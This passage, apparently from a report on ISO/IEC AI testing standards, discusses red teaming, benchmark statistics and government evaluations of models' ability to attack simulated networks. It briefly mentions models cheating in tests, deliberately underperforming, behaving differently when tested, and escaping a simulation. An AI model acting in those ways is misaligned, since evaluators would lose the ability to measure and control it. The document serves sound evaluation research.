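The two main methods in Part 8 are benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, the tester decides in advance what to compare the results against. For example, a tester could send a chatbot 500 fixed requests for help with crimes and count how many it refuses. A red team would read the refusals and reword the requests until the chatbot complied with some of them. Another laboratory can repeat the benchmark exactly, while the red team can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in it. ISO/IEC consider the methods complementary and want to describe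 the limitations of each.

Part 8 will be a qualitative specification that describes what an assessment should cover and how to approach it, but does not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. This makes results harder to compare. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, and two laboratories test it in line with Part 8. If one tries 50 prompts, it has about a 61% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If the other tries 5,000, it will see about 50.

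There is good reason not to set a minimum, though, because the right number depends on what the tester wants to conclude. A single genuine success can show that a model can do something, but it takes hundreds of failures to show that it rarely succeeds. ISO/IEC could instead require laboratories to report how many prompts they used and how uncertain the result is. The draft may already do this, since its scope includes the analysis and documentation of results.

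### Does Part 8 cover an agent with tools?

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in repeated steps. The model in the network attack is an agent, but neither the scope nor the proposal for Part 8 mentions agents.

The proposal limits red teaming in Part 8 to attacks made through prompts. It excludes wider cybersecurity penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. It also excludes model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's behaviour, and data poisoning, which corrupts that data. The running task looks like a penetration test, but the exclusions don't settle the matter because they concern attacks on the AI system, which in this task is the attacker.

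The words "text-to-text" are a bigger obstacle, because the evaluator wants to know what an agent's commands do to the network, and the text alone may not show that. A model can write a correct command that fails because a server is down, or output a false report of copying a file that it never reached. One could still argue that an agent qualifies, because the model receives text (the output of its last command) and returns text (the next command), much as in code generation, which the proposal lists as a use.

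On the most natural reading, Part 8 would apply to the conversation but not the attack. An evaluator could use it in the plan's system tests to check whether the finished product refuses requests to break into a network. Claiming that the attack conforms to Part 8 would be unwise unless the published text covers agents.

### What Part 8 takes from 23282 and Part 7

Part 8 will rely on ISO/IEC 23282 for the evaluation of language. Under the proposal, Part 8 will contain normative references to that standard, so anyone who claims conformity with Part 8 may also have to follow parts of 23282. Since June, 23282 has advanced from a committee draft to a Draft International Standard, which was open for public enquiry in Germany from 4 September to 4 November 2026.

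ISO/IEC 23282, *Artificial Intelligence. Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*, covers measuring the quality of a system's results to assess its functional suitability. This approach is better suited to evaluating translation than to evaluating dangerous capabilities, which can improve a system's functional suitability. The standard will include requirements for implementing each metric.

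*Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) shows some of these requirements from an early draft. Davenport belongs to the working group on language but was giving his personal views. One clause covers BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many word sequences in the output also appear in a human translation. A tester who uses BLEU has to state the longest sequence counted, how the software splits text into tokens, whether capital letters matter and several other settings.

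An example shows why the settings matter. Suppose the human translation is "the server rejected the password" and the machine's is "the server accepted the password". Four of the five single words match, as do two of the four pairs, but no sequence of three words does. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares, so the score out of 100 depends on the longest sequence counted:

| Longest sequence counted | Calculation | BLEU score |
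|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 4/5 | 80 |
| 2 words | √(4/5 × 2/4) | 63 |
| 4 words, a common choice | One share is 0, so the mean is 0 | 0 |

According to Davenport, people usually perceive translations with scores above 40 as high quality. The machine's sentence scores well above 40 under two of these settings, although it means the opposite of the original. Testers normally calculate BLEU over a whole collection of texts, which makes such extremes less likely, but a score without its settings is still hard to interpret.

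BLEU measures overlap with reference text, so it is no use for scoring the network attack, where many different commands would work. The clause's reporting rule is more useful, because it requires the tester to report each setting but leaves the choice of most settings open. The same approach would suit the harness, the token budget and the number of runs.

The number of tests was also still an open question for 23282, and Davenport asked his audience for ideas. He gave the example of a system that identifies languages. He can tell English from French with five words, but American and British English are much harder to tell apart, so no single sample size suits every pair.

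For red teaming, Part 8 will build on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. The scope of Part 7 covers terms, risks, objectives, attack vectors (the routes an attacker can use), planning, execution and reporting. It is meant for all types of AI system, so it could apply to an agent even if Part 8 doesn't. Its methods will align with the 29119 processes "as appropriate", which gives red teams some freedom. Red teams often work as exploratory testers do, but they can agree their objectives and limits in advance, keep a log, and write an incident report for each attack that works.

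### Building a benchmark

ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (TR 42106, 2026) defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made". The earlier limit of 2% on successful attacks would be a benchmark in this sense. In machine learning, and in this section, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Part 8 will build on TR 42106, so its readers may encounter both meanings.

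TR 42106 examines whether targets should vary with a system's complexity and effect on people. ISO/IEC contrast a simple model that estimates disposable income to choose advertisements with a large neural network that estimates it to decide on housing loans. The neural network would need stricter targets. This principle is sensible for dangerous capabilities too, but the three case examples in the contents list concern job training, recognising what users want and planning medical care.

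The first final draft of Part 3 also deals with benchmarks. ISO/IEC list performance benchmarking as a method of evaluation and give the subject an informative annex of about two pages. The draft's abbreviations include HELM, a framework for evaluating language models, and EEMBC, a consortium that benchmarks small processors, so the annex probably mentions both. Two pages are enough for an introduction, but someone who wants to build a benchmark will need more detail. The work usually involves these steps:

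1. Define the ability to measure, such as moving from one machine to another inside a network.
2. Write or collect tasks that require this ability.
3. Write a scoring rule, and run it on known good and bad solutions.
4. Ask people to attempt the tasks, to confirm that they are possible and find out how hard they are.
5. Keep some tasks private, so that developers can't train models on them.

The last step resembles a practice in school examinations. Davenport points out that language examinations include "unseen translations" because teachers would otherwise teach to the test.

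The step with human participants is expensive, so institutes often do only part of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of short hacking tasks whose difficulty is measured by how long experts take to complete them. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the suite can't measure how far the model's ability exceeds what the hardest task requires. Without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon at all.

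Accuracy can also be a misleading score when one outcome is rare. Davenport describes two tests for a cancer that affects 1% of people. One always reports "no cancer" and is wrong 1% of the time. The other finds every cancer but also flags 2% of healthy people, so it is wrong 1.98% of the time. The first is more accurate but useless. Similarly, if 1% of the requests in a safeguard benchmark are harmful, a model that answers everything handles 99% of them correctly. The tester should therefore report both the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses.

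### When the benchmark is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems. A model tries to fix each one, and automated tests check its solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

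The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore score as low as 83.6% if the flawed tests rejected all its solutions to those 82. The 59.4% share does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to examine problems on which models did badly, and these are more likely to have faulty tests.

Faulty tests lower a model's score, while familiarity with the problems raises it. These errors may not cancel out, and their net effect can differ from model to model.

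In the network attack, a faulty scoring program could make the model look safer than it is. For example, if the program accepts the random string only on a line of its own and the model puts it in the middle of a sentence, the program records a failure even though the model has copied the file. Specialists should therefore read a sample of the failed runs as well as the successful ones. They should also check the scoring program before the test begins by giving it correct answers in several formats.

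### A network range with 32 steps

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. AISI measured the effect of token budgets on the 32-step attack using a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The aim is to steal data from a protected internal database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it skips the break-in that begins the running task.

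According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the range's 32 steps form nine milestones, and a model gets credit for each milestone it reaches on the way to the database. The steps include scanning the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The agent is fairly simple, with a standard set of hacking tools and a harness that uses compaction in long runs.

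In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven incomplete ones must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

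The average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks measure different things. If a model had a 96% chance of success at every step and one failure ended the run, it would complete all 32 steps in about 27% of runs (0.96³²). At 98% per step, it would do so in about 52%, so a small gain in reliability can almost double the number of complete attacks. On the real range, a model can retry a failed step, so one failure need not end the run. But the calculation shows why success on short exercises is a poor guide to success in a long attack. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises that test single skills, a lower rate than a 32-step attack would seem to need if the model had only one try at each step.

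### What ten runs can show

Three genuine successes in ten runs show that the model can complete the range, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%.

The interval contains every success rate compatible with the result. At its lower limit, a true rate of 6.7%, ten runs would produce three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. At its upper limit, 65.2%, they would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For the later checkpoint's 6 in 10, the same method gives an interval of about 26% to 88%.

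The later checkpoint finished twice as often, but chance could explain the difference. Fisher's exact test gives a way to check. There were 20 runs in total, and 9 of them succeeded. If both checkpoints were equally good, those nine successes would fall between the two groups of ten at random. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall in the first group is:

P(k) = C(9, k) × C(11, 10 − k) / C(20, 10)

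C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For k = 3 this gives 84 × 330 / 184,756, or about 15%. Adding the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as three and six gives p ≈ 0.37, so two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

The checkpoints may still differ in capability. AISI describes the later one as stronger and has other evidence for this. The earlier checkpoint never completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", while the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the difference has p ≈ 0.21. Both results suggest an improvement, but neither is strong evidence on its own.

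An evaluator would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. At 100 million tokens per run, 45 runs of each of the two checkpoints would use up to 9 billion tokens. An institute with a limited budget may reasonably prefer to use some of those tokens on more networks.

### When no run succeeds

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", so Claude Opus 4.6's ten earlier runs must all have failed. Opus 4.6's measured success rate is 0%, but its true rate could be much higher.

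If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, p is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The two-sided 95% interval would extend to 31%, so a report should state which method it used.

| Runs without a success | One-sided 95% upper bound |
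|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | Just under 2% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

For larger numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3/n. To get it below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 independent runs with no successes.

The table shows that the example test plan has too few runs to verify the example requirement, which allows the model to copy the protected file in no more than 2% of runs. Even if the model never copies the file in the 100 planned full runs, the upper bound is 3%, so the evaluator can't conclude with 95% confidence that the model meets the limit. The evaluator would need 149 runs in which the model never copies the file, or 236 in which it does so at most once.

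Attackers can also repeat their attempts. If an attack's true success rate is 26%, ten attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time, so ten failed attacks in a test are compatible with a 95% chance of success for an attacker who also tries ten times. The same holds for 299 failed attacks and an attacker who tries 299 times. An evaluator who expects patient attackers needs far more runs than the attackers will make, or another kind of evidence.

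Some of that evidence is already in the transcripts. A model that reaches step 30 in every run and a model that never gets past step 2 both score zero out of ten, but the first is much closer to completing the attack. The evaluator should report how far each run got and what stopped it.

### A bound for one configuration

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success. A fault in the simulated network that affects many runs at once breaks the independence assumption. For example, if a misconfigured server makes the protected file unreachable in all 299 runs, the formula still gives a bound of 1%, even though the result reflects only the misconfiguration.

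The bound applies only to the configuration tested, and better elicitation could raise the success rate. More runs reduce the uncertainty caused by chance, but not the uncertainty about untested configurations.

Such a result can quickly go out of date, as happened with "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that the first checkpoint's failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the range. The later checkpoint completed the whole range. Both checkpoints were called "Claude Mythos Preview", so it would have been wrong to treat the earlier failures as a fact about the product.

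Successful attacks are also limited evidence, because the ranges have no active defenders and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the result did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test plan for the running task specifies a hardened network, so the evaluator can't simply reuse these success rates.

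Running the same model on several networks makes the result more general but complicates the statistics. Suppose the evaluator runs the model 30 times on each of ten networks. If a model that fails once on a network tends to fail there again, the 300 runs contain less information than 300 independent ones. If the correlation between runs on the same network were 0.1, to take an invented figure, a standard correction would divide 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. That would leave the equivalent of about 77 independent runs and raise the rough upper bound from 1% to 4%. The evaluator still learns more about attacks in general than from 300 runs on one network, because the model has ten different chances to find a weakness.

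### How evaluators work today

ISO/IEC based the proposal for Part 8 partly on the practice of government AI safety institutes, which usually combine benchmarks with red teaming. The proposal cites joint tests by the institutes' international network in November 2024 and February 2025, and a guide to red teaming from Japan's institute. It also names two open-source testing tools, Moonshot and Inspect, and describes prompt-based attacks as the main form of red teaming in government and industry. That description now looks dated, since the UK's institute gives agents tools and lets them work through entire simulated networks.

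The table compares the proposal with what AISI and NIST's centre, CAISI, do in the evaluations described so far.

| Subject | Part 8, as proposed | Practice at AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Text-to-text systems | Includes agents with tools |
| Number of runs | No minimum | AISI states it for each model: 5 to 15 on "The Last Ones" |
| Token budget | Not mentioned | AISI uses 2.5 million per task to compare models over time, and up to 100 million on ranges |
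| Cheating | Not mentioned | Both institutes review transcripts for it |
| Limits of the method | Guidance on advantages and limitations | AISI names the defences that its ranges lack |

The lower of AISI's two token budgets, a fixed limit of 2.5 million, lets it compare models from different years, but AISI says that results under this limit understate what recent models can do. A standard that aims mainly at comparable results, as Singapore wants, might favour the low limit, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs the high one. Part 8 would help both if it required laboratories to state which aim they had chosen.

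AISI also gives an example of how to read a time horizon in full. The estimate holds for AISI's own test set-up and token limit, and only for tasks similar to those in its suite. The proposal for Part 8 contains no such example, but one would be easy to add.

AISI gives uncertainty ranges for its time horizons that account for the choice of both tasks and runs, but its graphs for "The Last Ones" show the lowest and highest number of steps that any run reached. That range can only get wider as AISI adds runs, whereas a confidence interval for the average normally gets narrower, so a reader could mistake a well-tested model for an unpredictable one. AISI publishes the number of successes and attempts, so anyone can calculate the missing interval.

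The lack of defenders may be harder to fix. AISI expects that undefended ranges will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it is building ranges with monitoring and staff who respond to attacks. Evaluators will have to record each of these additions as another test setting. They also need to count two kinds of failure separately, because a model may fail on a defended range either because it could not attack the network or because it attacked competently and was caught.

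## What conformity shows, and whether to extend the standards

The evaluator has to report the test results to people who did not see the tests run, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 sets out the documents for this. A laboratory that produces these documents and follows the processes in 29119-2 can claim conformity ("conformance" in the standards) with both.

### Records and reports

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 provides templates for the documents that the processes in 29119-2 produce. An organisation using them writes a general test policy. Test managers write the plan, status reports and a completion report. Testers write the test cases and procedures, the requirements for test data and the test environment, reports on whether both are ready, an execution log, the actual results and incident reports.

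For the network attack, these documents let an outsider trace a reported result back to the run that produced it. Suppose the completion report records eight successes and a reader doubts one of them. The execution log shows that it was run 37 and who was responsible. The test case gives the model's starting position, the readiness report shows that every server was working, and the actual results include the string that the model returned.

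Most readers will see only the completion report. ISO/IEC define it as a summary of the testing performed, so it can meet the definition without mentioning the harnesses and token budgets that nobody tried. Under 29119-2, completing a test also means keeping useful materials for later. The evaluator should keep the simulated network and the harness so that another team can repeat the test or give a new model the same task.

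### Full and tailored conformance

A laboratory can claim full conformance with 29119-2 if it meets every requirement for the processes in the standard. If it leaves some out, it can claim tailored conformance, provided that it records what it omitted and why. For example, a small laboratory might have no organisation-wide test policy but follow everything else. Tailored conformance is hard to interpret without the list of omissions, because a missing policy matters little for the network attack, but missing incident reports could hide an escape from the simulation.

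Simon Morley, a tester who read the first edition, concludes in *ISO 29119 Questions* (The Tester's Headache, 2014) that a statement of conformance "potentially doesn't say so much". An organisation might claim full conformance without understanding what it has agreed to. Another might not conform because it sees the standard as an obstacle to good testing, yet be able to demonstrate that it knows what it is doing.

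Nobody can claim either kind of conformance with TR 29119-11, because a Technical Report contains no requirements. A laboratory breaks no rule by skipping metamorphic testing, for example, so a customer who reads "tested in line with TR 29119-11" learns only that the laboratory has read the report. An International Standard can also lack requirements. Morley points out that the first edition of 29119-1, on concepts and definitions, was informative, so there was nothing in it to conform to.

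### Two laboratories and one model

Suppose a developer asks two laboratories whether the same version of a model meets the earlier example requirement, which allows the model to copy the protected file in at most 2% of runs with its safeguards disabled. Both laboratories use the same simulated network and claim full conformance with 29119-2. The details in this table are invented but resemble the differences between real evaluations.

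| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Drops the oldest messages in long runs | Condenses old messages and keeps them |
| Token budget per run | 10 million | 100 million |
| Elicitation | One person for two days | Two specialists for four weeks |
| Completion criterion | 150 full runs | 50 full runs |
| Genuine successes | 0 | 9 |
| Success rate | Below 2% (one-sided 95% upper bound) | 18% (95% interval about 9% to 31%) |
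| Conclusion | The model meets the requirement | The model does not meet the requirement |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the disagreement. If the two set-ups were equally effective and the runs independent, the probability of all nine successes falling among B's 50 runs would be about two in a million.

Neither laboratory broke a rule. Each wrote its own plan, checked the environment against its own requirements, kept a log and met its own completion criterion. But because the requirement refers to the tools and instructions "listed in the test plan", and the two plans differed, the laboratories tested different requirements with the same wording.

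B's result shows whether the model can carry out the attack. A's figure is correct for A's configuration, but it will badly mislead a reader who takes it as a fact about the model. Someone who asks only for "a test that conforms to 29119" could receive either report.

The records can still help explain the disagreement. If A's log shows that 130 of its 150 runs stopped at the token limit, the budget is an obvious possible cause. Each laboratory could then rerun its own harness with the other's budget. If the model starts to succeed in A's harness once it has 100 million tokens, the small budget was at least part of the cause. But 29119-3 has no heading for elicitation and covers the token budget only in general terms. A could omit both from its report and still reasonably claim conformity, and then nobody outside A would know what to investigate first.

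The developer could prevent some of this by writing the configuration into the requirement. The two laboratories would then probably agree, but both could get the wrong answer if the developer chose a weak harness.

Test results for the pedestrian detector are much easier to reproduce. Two laboratories with the same detector, the same 5,000 labelled adults and the same rule for counting a match should count almost the same number of missed people. If one counts 40 and the other 90, somebody has probably made a mistake, and the logs should help to find it.

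### The petition against the 29119 series

Software testers argued about what conformity is worth long before SC 42 published anything on testing AI. In August 2014, the International Society for Software Testing started a petition to stop the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing. ISO had already published three parts. According to testing consultant Michael Bolton's blog, DevelopSense, a conference talk by James Christie had prompted several people to act. ISO's rules require consensus, and the petitioners wanted to show that skilled testers did not agree.

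Bolton signed the petition to stop ISO 29119. TechWell's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ISO 29119* (2014), whose writer also signed, predicted that an industry of compliance and training would grow up around an expensive, complicated standard. Cem Kaner asked others to sign in *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119* (2014). He had worked on the IEEE standards that preceded the series and had left IEEE in protest at how it made them. He and Bolton belong to the context-driven school, which holds that the right way to test depends on the project. Neither expected to stop the standard, but they wanted their objection on record in case a lawyer or auditor later asked why a tester had not followed it.

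Their main objection was that the standard rewards documents over skilled testing. In InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* (2014), Christie describes the documentation effort as largely wasted and a distraction from useful preparation. In DevelopSense's *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy*, Bolton thinks the focus on documents and process models displaces "the skill set and the mindset of the individual tester", which he considers the most important part of testing. He also warns of goal displacement, in which an organisation works to satisfy the letter of the standard and neglects whether its product could harm someone.

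TechWell's *ISO 29119* (2014) reviews the first edition of 29119-3. The standard runs to 127 pages and repeats the same fields for every document, including an overview, a unique identifier, the issuing organisation, the approval authority and a change history. The reviewer thought ten pages would be enough, since ordinary version-control software already supplies much of this information. That is a fair complaint about length, but it doesn't show that the records are useless.

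Morley looked for evidence that following the process leads to good testing and that it works in "any organisation", as claimed, but found none for either. He argued that an organisation could produce masses of conforming documents and still test badly.

### The reply

Supporters of the standard answered that nobody had to use it. Stuart Reid, who led the working group and is now one of the convenors of JWG 2, had already described standards as "not compulsory unless mandated by an individual or an organization" in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards* (Reid, 2013). His critics were worried about such mandates. Christie expected buyers and lawyers to write the standard into contracts, so that companies would have to comply to win business.

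Reid also responded to the petition in September 2014, and Bolton quotes part of the response on DevelopSense. Reid denied that big business was driving the work and said that the seven editors came from a government department, a charity, a university and three testing consultancies, with one semi-retired. Bolton replied that his concern was conflict of interest, whatever the size of the businesses. He counted six of nine core members with apparent links to consultancies, some of which advertised services related to the standard. The editor from the charity had very recently left a company that sold such services. These links are a reason to check the standard's claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

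Other defenders questioned the petitioners' methods. Banks, a member of the British panel that followed the work, suggests in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* that objectors would achieve more through their national bodies. Bolton did not see why testers should have to defend their craft in a process that favours the determined and well-funded. Anne Mette Hass, an editor of 29119-3, commented on Bolton's blog, DevelopSense, that nobody had set out to harm anyone. Bolton replied that colleagues had counted more than 100 points at which an organisation must state whether it follows the standard or deviates from it.

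The petition did not stop the series. ISO/IEC/IEEE later reported that industry used 29119-3 widely and that national bodies had agreed to keep it, although some suggested improvements. In the 2021 edition of 29119-2, ISO/IEC replaced "test conditions", which users had found confusing, with the test models described earlier, and explained how teams that don't organise their work into projects can apply the standard. These changes address some complaints about usability but don't provide the evidence Morley asked for. The critics also had no measurements showing that conforming teams test worse.

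### What this means for dangerous capabilities

Goal displacement is more dangerous in a capability test than in most software testing. A payroll team that spends its time on paperwork and tests badly will find out when employees complain about their pay. But if an evaluator of the network attack spends three weeks on documents and one on elicitation, the model will probably succeed less often, and the evaluator will have thorough records and a reassuring conclusion. The error may go unnoticed until someone uses the model against a real company.

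Relying on skilled testers without records would not work either. A tester can demonstrate a bug they found, but if they report that a model failed to attack a network, they can only show what they tried. That negative result is weak evidence without a detailed record. The petitioners could agree with this, since Bolton wants testers' work to be "open to scrutiny".

The better response is to change what the records contain. A harness can automatically log times, versions, commands and token use, so people can focus on recording what software can't, such as why they rejected a harness or stopped trying to improve the instructions. At present, auditors can spot a missing approval authority more easily than a missing account of elicitation, although the account of elicitation matters far more.

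Kaner explained that a court may treat an ISO standard as the minimum acceptable practice, so a tester who departs from it is easier to accuse of negligence. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model later attacked a company could present laboratory A's report as evidence of reasonable care. A court might not accept this, but the developer would have a stronger argument than the quality of the test deserves. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities also presume that a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

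The dispute leaves open whether ISO and IEC should write standards for dangerous capabilities. They could adapt existing test methods, standardise only the process and reporting, or wait.

### Adapt existing methods

The draft second edition of the quality model, 25059, published in CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), favours adaptation. Its introduction states the "prevailing view" that AI needs "modified versions of existing software and hardware verification and validation techniques" and refers readers to the 42119 series for details.

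The committee concedes that the old methods have limits. It quotes a conclusion that conventional software testing can't always measure whether an AI system achieves "the planned and desired result". It also says it is widely recognised that existing frameworks don't deal well enough with AI's unpredictability and dependence on data, and reports that experts see a need for new standards.

The concession concerns results that somebody planned and wanted, but dangerous capabilities are often unplanned and unwanted. A committee could solve the problem described in the concession, and measure perfectly how well a model summarises documents, without learning whether the model can attack a network.

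The final draft of TS 42119-2 makes a bolder claim about process. It states that testers can use 29119-2 for any software-based system, including AI, and can meet the documentation requirements of 29119-3 for any AI system. Both claims are compatible with the case of the two laboratories, which is a reason not to make too much of them, because testers can properly document even a test that was too weak to find anything.

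There is a good case for adapting the techniques themselves. State diagrams, metamorphic relations and pairwise testing all help with the network attack, though each needs changes. A trial could show whether the changes are enough. An institute that has seen a model complete an attack could give the same model to ten laboratories and ask them to test it under the adapted standards, without telling them that it had succeeded. If eight reported that the model could not complete the attack, that would be strong evidence against using the adapted standards, especially if the laboratories had followed every step, because the fault would then lie with the standards.

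Evidence that models often behave differently under test would also count against it, unless someone found a modification that corrects for this.

### Standardise the process and leave hazard tests to specialists

ISO and IEC could instead agree on terms, process and reporting, and leave specialist institutes and developers to design tests for specific hazards. The proposal for Part 8, which sets no minimum number of prompts, supports such an agreement. In it, ISO/IEC describe methods for assessing quality and safety as "fragmented today, with little consistency in how to conduct them". They add that industry, including model developers, increasingly asks for standardised approaches, which they expect to make findings more reliable and trusted.

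The proposal draws on the practice of the government institutes, but it does not assign hazard tests to them or say that standards bodies should leave those tests to others. AISI builds its own cyber ranges and OpenAI sets its own capability thresholds, but this does not show whether either would want ISO to stay away from such tests. The full position therefore goes beyond the proposal, and ISO/IEC have not adopted it.

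Keeping test content out of the standards lets an institute replace an outdated range without waiting for national bodies to vote. Some test content, such as working exploits or instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, is also too sensitive to print in a document that anyone can buy. A common reporting format would have required laboratory A to state its token budget and that it spent two days on elicitation, and a careful reader would then have distrusted its conclusion.

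However, a report can accurately describe a poor test. A customer without expertise may not realise that two days is too short for a test, and a developer that designs its own test has an interest in the result. An institute may also have time to run specialist tests on only a few models.

To find out whether reporting is enough, several institutes could test the same model for the same hazard and exchange only their standardised reports. If their results differed and another team could not work out why from the reports, the format would have failed in its main purpose. If the team could explain the difference but the institutes could not agree on an adequate test, the standard would need to cover test design as well. It would also be a bad sign if customers treated all conforming reports as equally good, which the petitioners expected to happen with 29119.

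### Wait until the science settles

James Bach made the clearest case for waiting during the 2014 dispute. InfoQ quotes him as writing, "The craft is not ready for standards." He thought it would take years for all the recognised testing experts to agree on anything substantial. Bolton went further on DevelopSense, writing that there is "no place for standardization of testing" when technology development requires variation. He does value standards for physical things that have to fit together, such as screws, and he praised many standards for medical devices and avionics.

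Bach and Bolton were writing about ordinary software, so they should not be counted as opponents of standards for dangerous capabilities. But their argument may apply more strongly to those standards, because experts still disagree about how to count cheating, how much elicitation is enough and how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. A requirement written now could lock in one side's view for years.

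Standards can also take too long to approve to keep up with AI systems. The enquiry vote on the draft of 25059 lasted 12 weeks. In about the same length of time in 2025, OpenAI's best score on its hacking exercise nearly tripled. A standard that used that exercise as a difficult test would have needed revision before the national bodies finished voting on it.

Bolton also noticed in 2014 that parts of 29119, such as its model of test planning, had hardly changed in four years, even though smartphones and tablets had spread in that time. He took this as a sign that the standard had not developed seriously. But planning a test for a phone may be much like planning one for a desktop computer, in which case the model didn't need to change.

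On this second reading, ISO and IEC need not postpone any requirements that stay useful while models change. The headings of 29119-3 are some evidence that such requirements exist, because the 2021 edition has a place for the execution log, the state of the environment and the incident reports from a 2026 test of an AI agent. Agreement among experts would be further evidence. Several institutes could independently list what a report on the network attack must include. If all of them named the token budget, the harness, the elicitation effort, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating, ISO and IEC could require those items now, even if the institutes still disagreed about which network to attack.
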